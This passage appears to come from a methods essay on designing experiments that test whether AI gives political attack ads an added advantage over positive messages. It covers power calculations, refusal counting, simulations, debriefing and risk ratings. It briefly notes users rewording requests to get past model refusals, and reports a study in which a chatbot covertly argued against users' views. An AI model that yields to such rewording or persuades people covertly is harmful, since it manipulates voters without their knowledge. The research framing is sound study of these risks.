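AI's added advantage combines four averages, each with its own random error, so the first number in the formula doubles:

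people per group = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

With the same assumptions, each of the four groups needs about 4,520 people. The total is about 18,080, four times that of the two-group comparison. All 11 groups at that size would take almost 50,000 people. Hewitt and colleagues assumed a cost of $2.50 per participant for testing campaign ads. At that rate, the four main groups would cost about $45,000 and all 11 about $124,000, not including any follow-up survey. An AI company could easily afford this, but many academic researchers could not.

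The 12-point assumption is optimistic because it applies to G, the gap between two ratings, and a gap usually varies more than either rating. If each rating has a residual standard deviation of 12 and the two vary independently, the gap has a residual standard deviation of about 17. For a rough comparison, the published confidence interval from the first conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues implies a residual standard deviation of about 21 for changes in belief, if the two groups were equal in size.

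| Assumed residual standard deviation | People per group, two groups | People per group, four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2,260 | 4,520 |
| 17 | 4,540 | 9,070 |
| 21 | 6,920 | 13,850 |

A small pilot would show which row is closest. Measuring effects on vote intention takes even more people. In an evenly split race, detecting a 1-percentage-point difference between two groups takes about 39,000 people per group, unless researchers can adjust for how people planned to vote beforehand.

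The formulas also treat each kind of message as if it were a single thing, although some attacks are much better than others. With only one AI attack and one AI positive message, the test would mostly show which of those two ads was better. If the true effects of different messages have a standard deviation of τ, and each group sees m different messages, the smallest added advantage the test can reliably detect is

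2.8 × √(4 × (σ² ÷ n + τ² ÷ m))

where n is the number of people per group. Campaigns' own ads had a τ between 0.3 and 1.4 points for vote choice, so 1 is a reasonable guess. With 4,520 people per group and one message per group, the test can detect only an added advantage of 5.7 points or more. With 50 messages per group, the figure drops to 1.3. Recruiting more people can't make up for having too few messages.

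The follow-up survey will be less sensitive because some participants will drop out. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiment, 3,412 of the 5,198 participants came back after five weeks. At that rate, 4,520 people per group would shrink to about 2,970, enough to detect an added advantage of about 1.2 points if we ignore differences between messages. If 40 percent of an effect remains by then, the initial advantage would have to be about 3 points for the follow-up to detect it, so a test of this size could miss a smaller advantage that lasts.

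### Mistakes that could reverse the conclusion

In the invented results, the AI attack did 43 percent more damage to Lind than the human attack did. A researcher who asked only about Lind would mistake this for strong evidence that AI favors attack, because they would miss the extra point Ortiz lost by using AI to attack and the gain from Ortiz's positive message.

A weak positive message causes a similar error. If "Ortiz cares about families" had a net effect of +0.5, an accurate attack about the rejected grant would appear to have an advantage of 2.5 points. Akbulut and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. Their AI appeared to have less effect in the health experiments than in those on finance or policy, perhaps partly because the cards they compared it with were unusually persuasive on health. Those cards may have been more persuasive because they looked like reviews from other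 users.

Researchers need to count refusals separately. Suppose a model writes every positive message it is asked for but only 60 percent of the attacks. The positive messages have a net effect of +3, and the attacks it writes have a net effect of +5. If the researchers count each refusal as zero, the average for attacks is also +3, and the model seems to have no attack advantage. Yet a campaign that rewords its request until the model agrees gets the +5. Both averages are useful, because the +3 applies to campaigns that accept a refusal and the +5 to campaigns that get around it.

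Dropping the refusals can also mislead, because a model may refuse the harshest attacks or those with the weakest evidence. The remaining attacks would then cover different subjects from the positive messages. In their experiment with a truthful GPT-4o, Costello and colleagues therefore compared only cases in which the model would have argued either side. Promoting the conspiracy theory still had an effect about 3 points smaller than refuting it. For campaign ads, researchers could request both an attack and a positive message from every fact sheet and compare only the sheets for which the model wrote both.

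Researchers can simulate thousands of voters for very little money. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 predicted 476 effects from 70 survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and it did about as well as human forecasters or better. But a high correlation doesn't mean the predicted sizes are right. A simulation that doubled every effect would have a perfect correlation, yet it would turn an attack advantage of 0.6 points into 1.2. The paper also warns about the many choices researchers make when they set up a simulation. If they try several models and prompts, they may choose the version that gives the answer they expected.

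Models may also misjudge the effect of their own writing. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested whether AI could make news more acceptable to readers from the other party. It used OpenAI's o3-mini to simulate 176 Republican participants, each with the age, gender, race and survey scores of a real participant. The model overestimated how well the AI's changes would work. If a model overestimates the effect of its attacks more than that of its positive messages, simulated voters will show an attack advantage that real voters don't.

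Simulations can still help. According to *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), giving simulated responses some weight may improve an estimate from a small human sample, if they contain real information about the effect. One way to set the weight is

weight on the human result = B ÷ (B + V)

where V is the squared standard error of the human result and B is the average squared error of the simulation in past tests. If the human estimate has a standard error of 0.5 and the simulation is typically off by 1.5 points, the human result gets 90 percent of the weight. Without past tests on attack and positive messages, nobody knows B, and the simulation is useful only for discarding weak drafts before people see them.

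The last common mistake is to treat "no significant difference" as proof that two messages work equally well. In the invented results, the AI attack advantage is 0.0. With 4,520 people per group and a residual standard deviation of 12, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to +0.5, if we ignore differences between messages. A test with 300 people per group could also produce an estimate of 0.0, but its interval would run from −1.9 to +1.9, which would not rule out a large advantage for either attack or defense.

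To avoid this, researchers should decide beforehand on a margin, the smallest advantage that would matter in practice. If the margin is 1 point, the larger test shows that attacks and positive messages work about equally well, and the smaller one is inconclusive. Costello and colleagues report a similar limit for every null result.

### Invented candidates and debriefing

Using invented candidates protects real people from false or unfair attacks and keeps the test from influencing an election. It also lets researchers control the facts. Participants shouldn't be able to look the candidates up. Akbulut and colleagues used invented organizations and told participants not to leave the browser window during the experiment, to prevent such searches.

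As in earlier experiments with fictional politicians, each message has more influence than it would in a real race. This wouldn't affect the comparison if attacks and positive messages gained equally, but attacks may gain more because voters have no good memories of Lind to weigh against them. Researchers can check by repeating the test with real candidates from a past race in another state, using only accurate claims. Participants will know something about the parties and perhaps the candidates, but the test can't affect votes in a race that is already over.

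Afterward, the researchers have to tell participants what they made up. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a required quiz. It may also help to answer the specific claims each person saw, as the AI corrections in the conspiracy experiments did.

Timing the debriefing is harder, because debriefing people after the first survey would ruin the follow-up. This is why the 2020 fact-check experiments couldn't measure how long the effects of the false claims lasted. Researchers can more easily justify waiting a month if the candidates are invented, because nobody can vote for or against them in the meantime. They should then debrief everyone, including people who skip the second survey. But if an ad contains a false claim about the real world, such as an invented statistic about hospital closures, they should debrief people immediately.

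### What to publish

Researchers should publish the design, the fact sheets, the number of refusals and the results for every group, including groups that showed no effect. Publishing the most effective attacks is riskier. Even if the candidates are invented, a campaign or another model could learn to write better messages from a collection ranked by effectiveness.

In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each step. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the much larger GPT-4o. Anyone with the same data could do this without the safeguards of a commercial model.

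For the later contest with expert humans, the researchers shared their code, the data behind their results and 24 example conversations. They kept the other transcripts private, partly because these contained personal information and partly because someone could use them to train persuasive models. As a result, outsiders can't check whether the attacks and positive messages were comparable. A company testing for an attack advantage could publish a random sample of messages without their scores and let independent researchers examine the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

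### Using the results in a risk rating

A company's risk rating should list attack advantage separately from overall persuasive power, because a single score could hide it. With a margin set in advance, the company could use rules like these:

| Result for AI's added advantage | What the rating should reflect |
|---|---|
| Whole interval above the margin, and a clear advantage remains after a realistic rebuttal | A specific risk that the model helps attackers |
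| Whole interval above the margin, but a rebuttal removes the advantage | A risk when targets can't reply widely or in time, especially just before an election |
| Whole interval between minus and plus the margin | No meaningful tilt toward attack or positive messages, though overall persuasive power may still be a concern |
| Any other result | Not enough evidence for a rating, unless the interval at least rules out an advantage above the margin |

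A rebuttal is "realistic" if it reaches as many people as replies in actual campaigns do, and as quickly. The company should also report how often the model refuses to write attacks and how easily users can get around its refusals.

The rating also has to account for how people would encounter the messages. Velez and colleagues compared two ways of delivering the same kind of argument. In one, a chatbot that people used for ordinary tasks over eight weeks quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fit the conversation. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. In the other, people in a paid survey had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. On a hypothetical ballot measure, the estimates were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

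The main reason was that the subject rarely came up. The researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to encourage people to discuss it, but 40 percent of those assigned to the persuasive chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned the policy. A company that rated the risk of hidden persuasion from the paid conversation alone would overestimate it about tenfold.

The smaller figure would be just as misleading for attack ads, because a campaign can pay to show voters an ad whether or not they bring up Lind. A rating should therefore give separate estimates for ads, for chatbots that voters choose to use, and for assistants that raise politics unprompted. To estimate the effect of ads roughly, suppose AI gives attacks an added advantage of 1 rating point per viewer, a fifth of voters see the attack, and half the effect lasts until Election Day. The average change across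 the electorate is then 0.1 points, before any rebuttal. That would matter only in an extremely close race, but a campaign that reached most voters many times might have a larger effect.

A high rating wouldn't justify blocking every attack. Voters benefit from accurate criticism of Lind's hospital vote, and a model that refused to write it would protect incumbents with bad records. The company could first test whether an instruction to be truthful removes the advantage. Such an instruction removed most of GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracy theories. If accurate attacks still have an advantage, helping targets reply quickly makes more sense than stopping their opponents from criticizing them.
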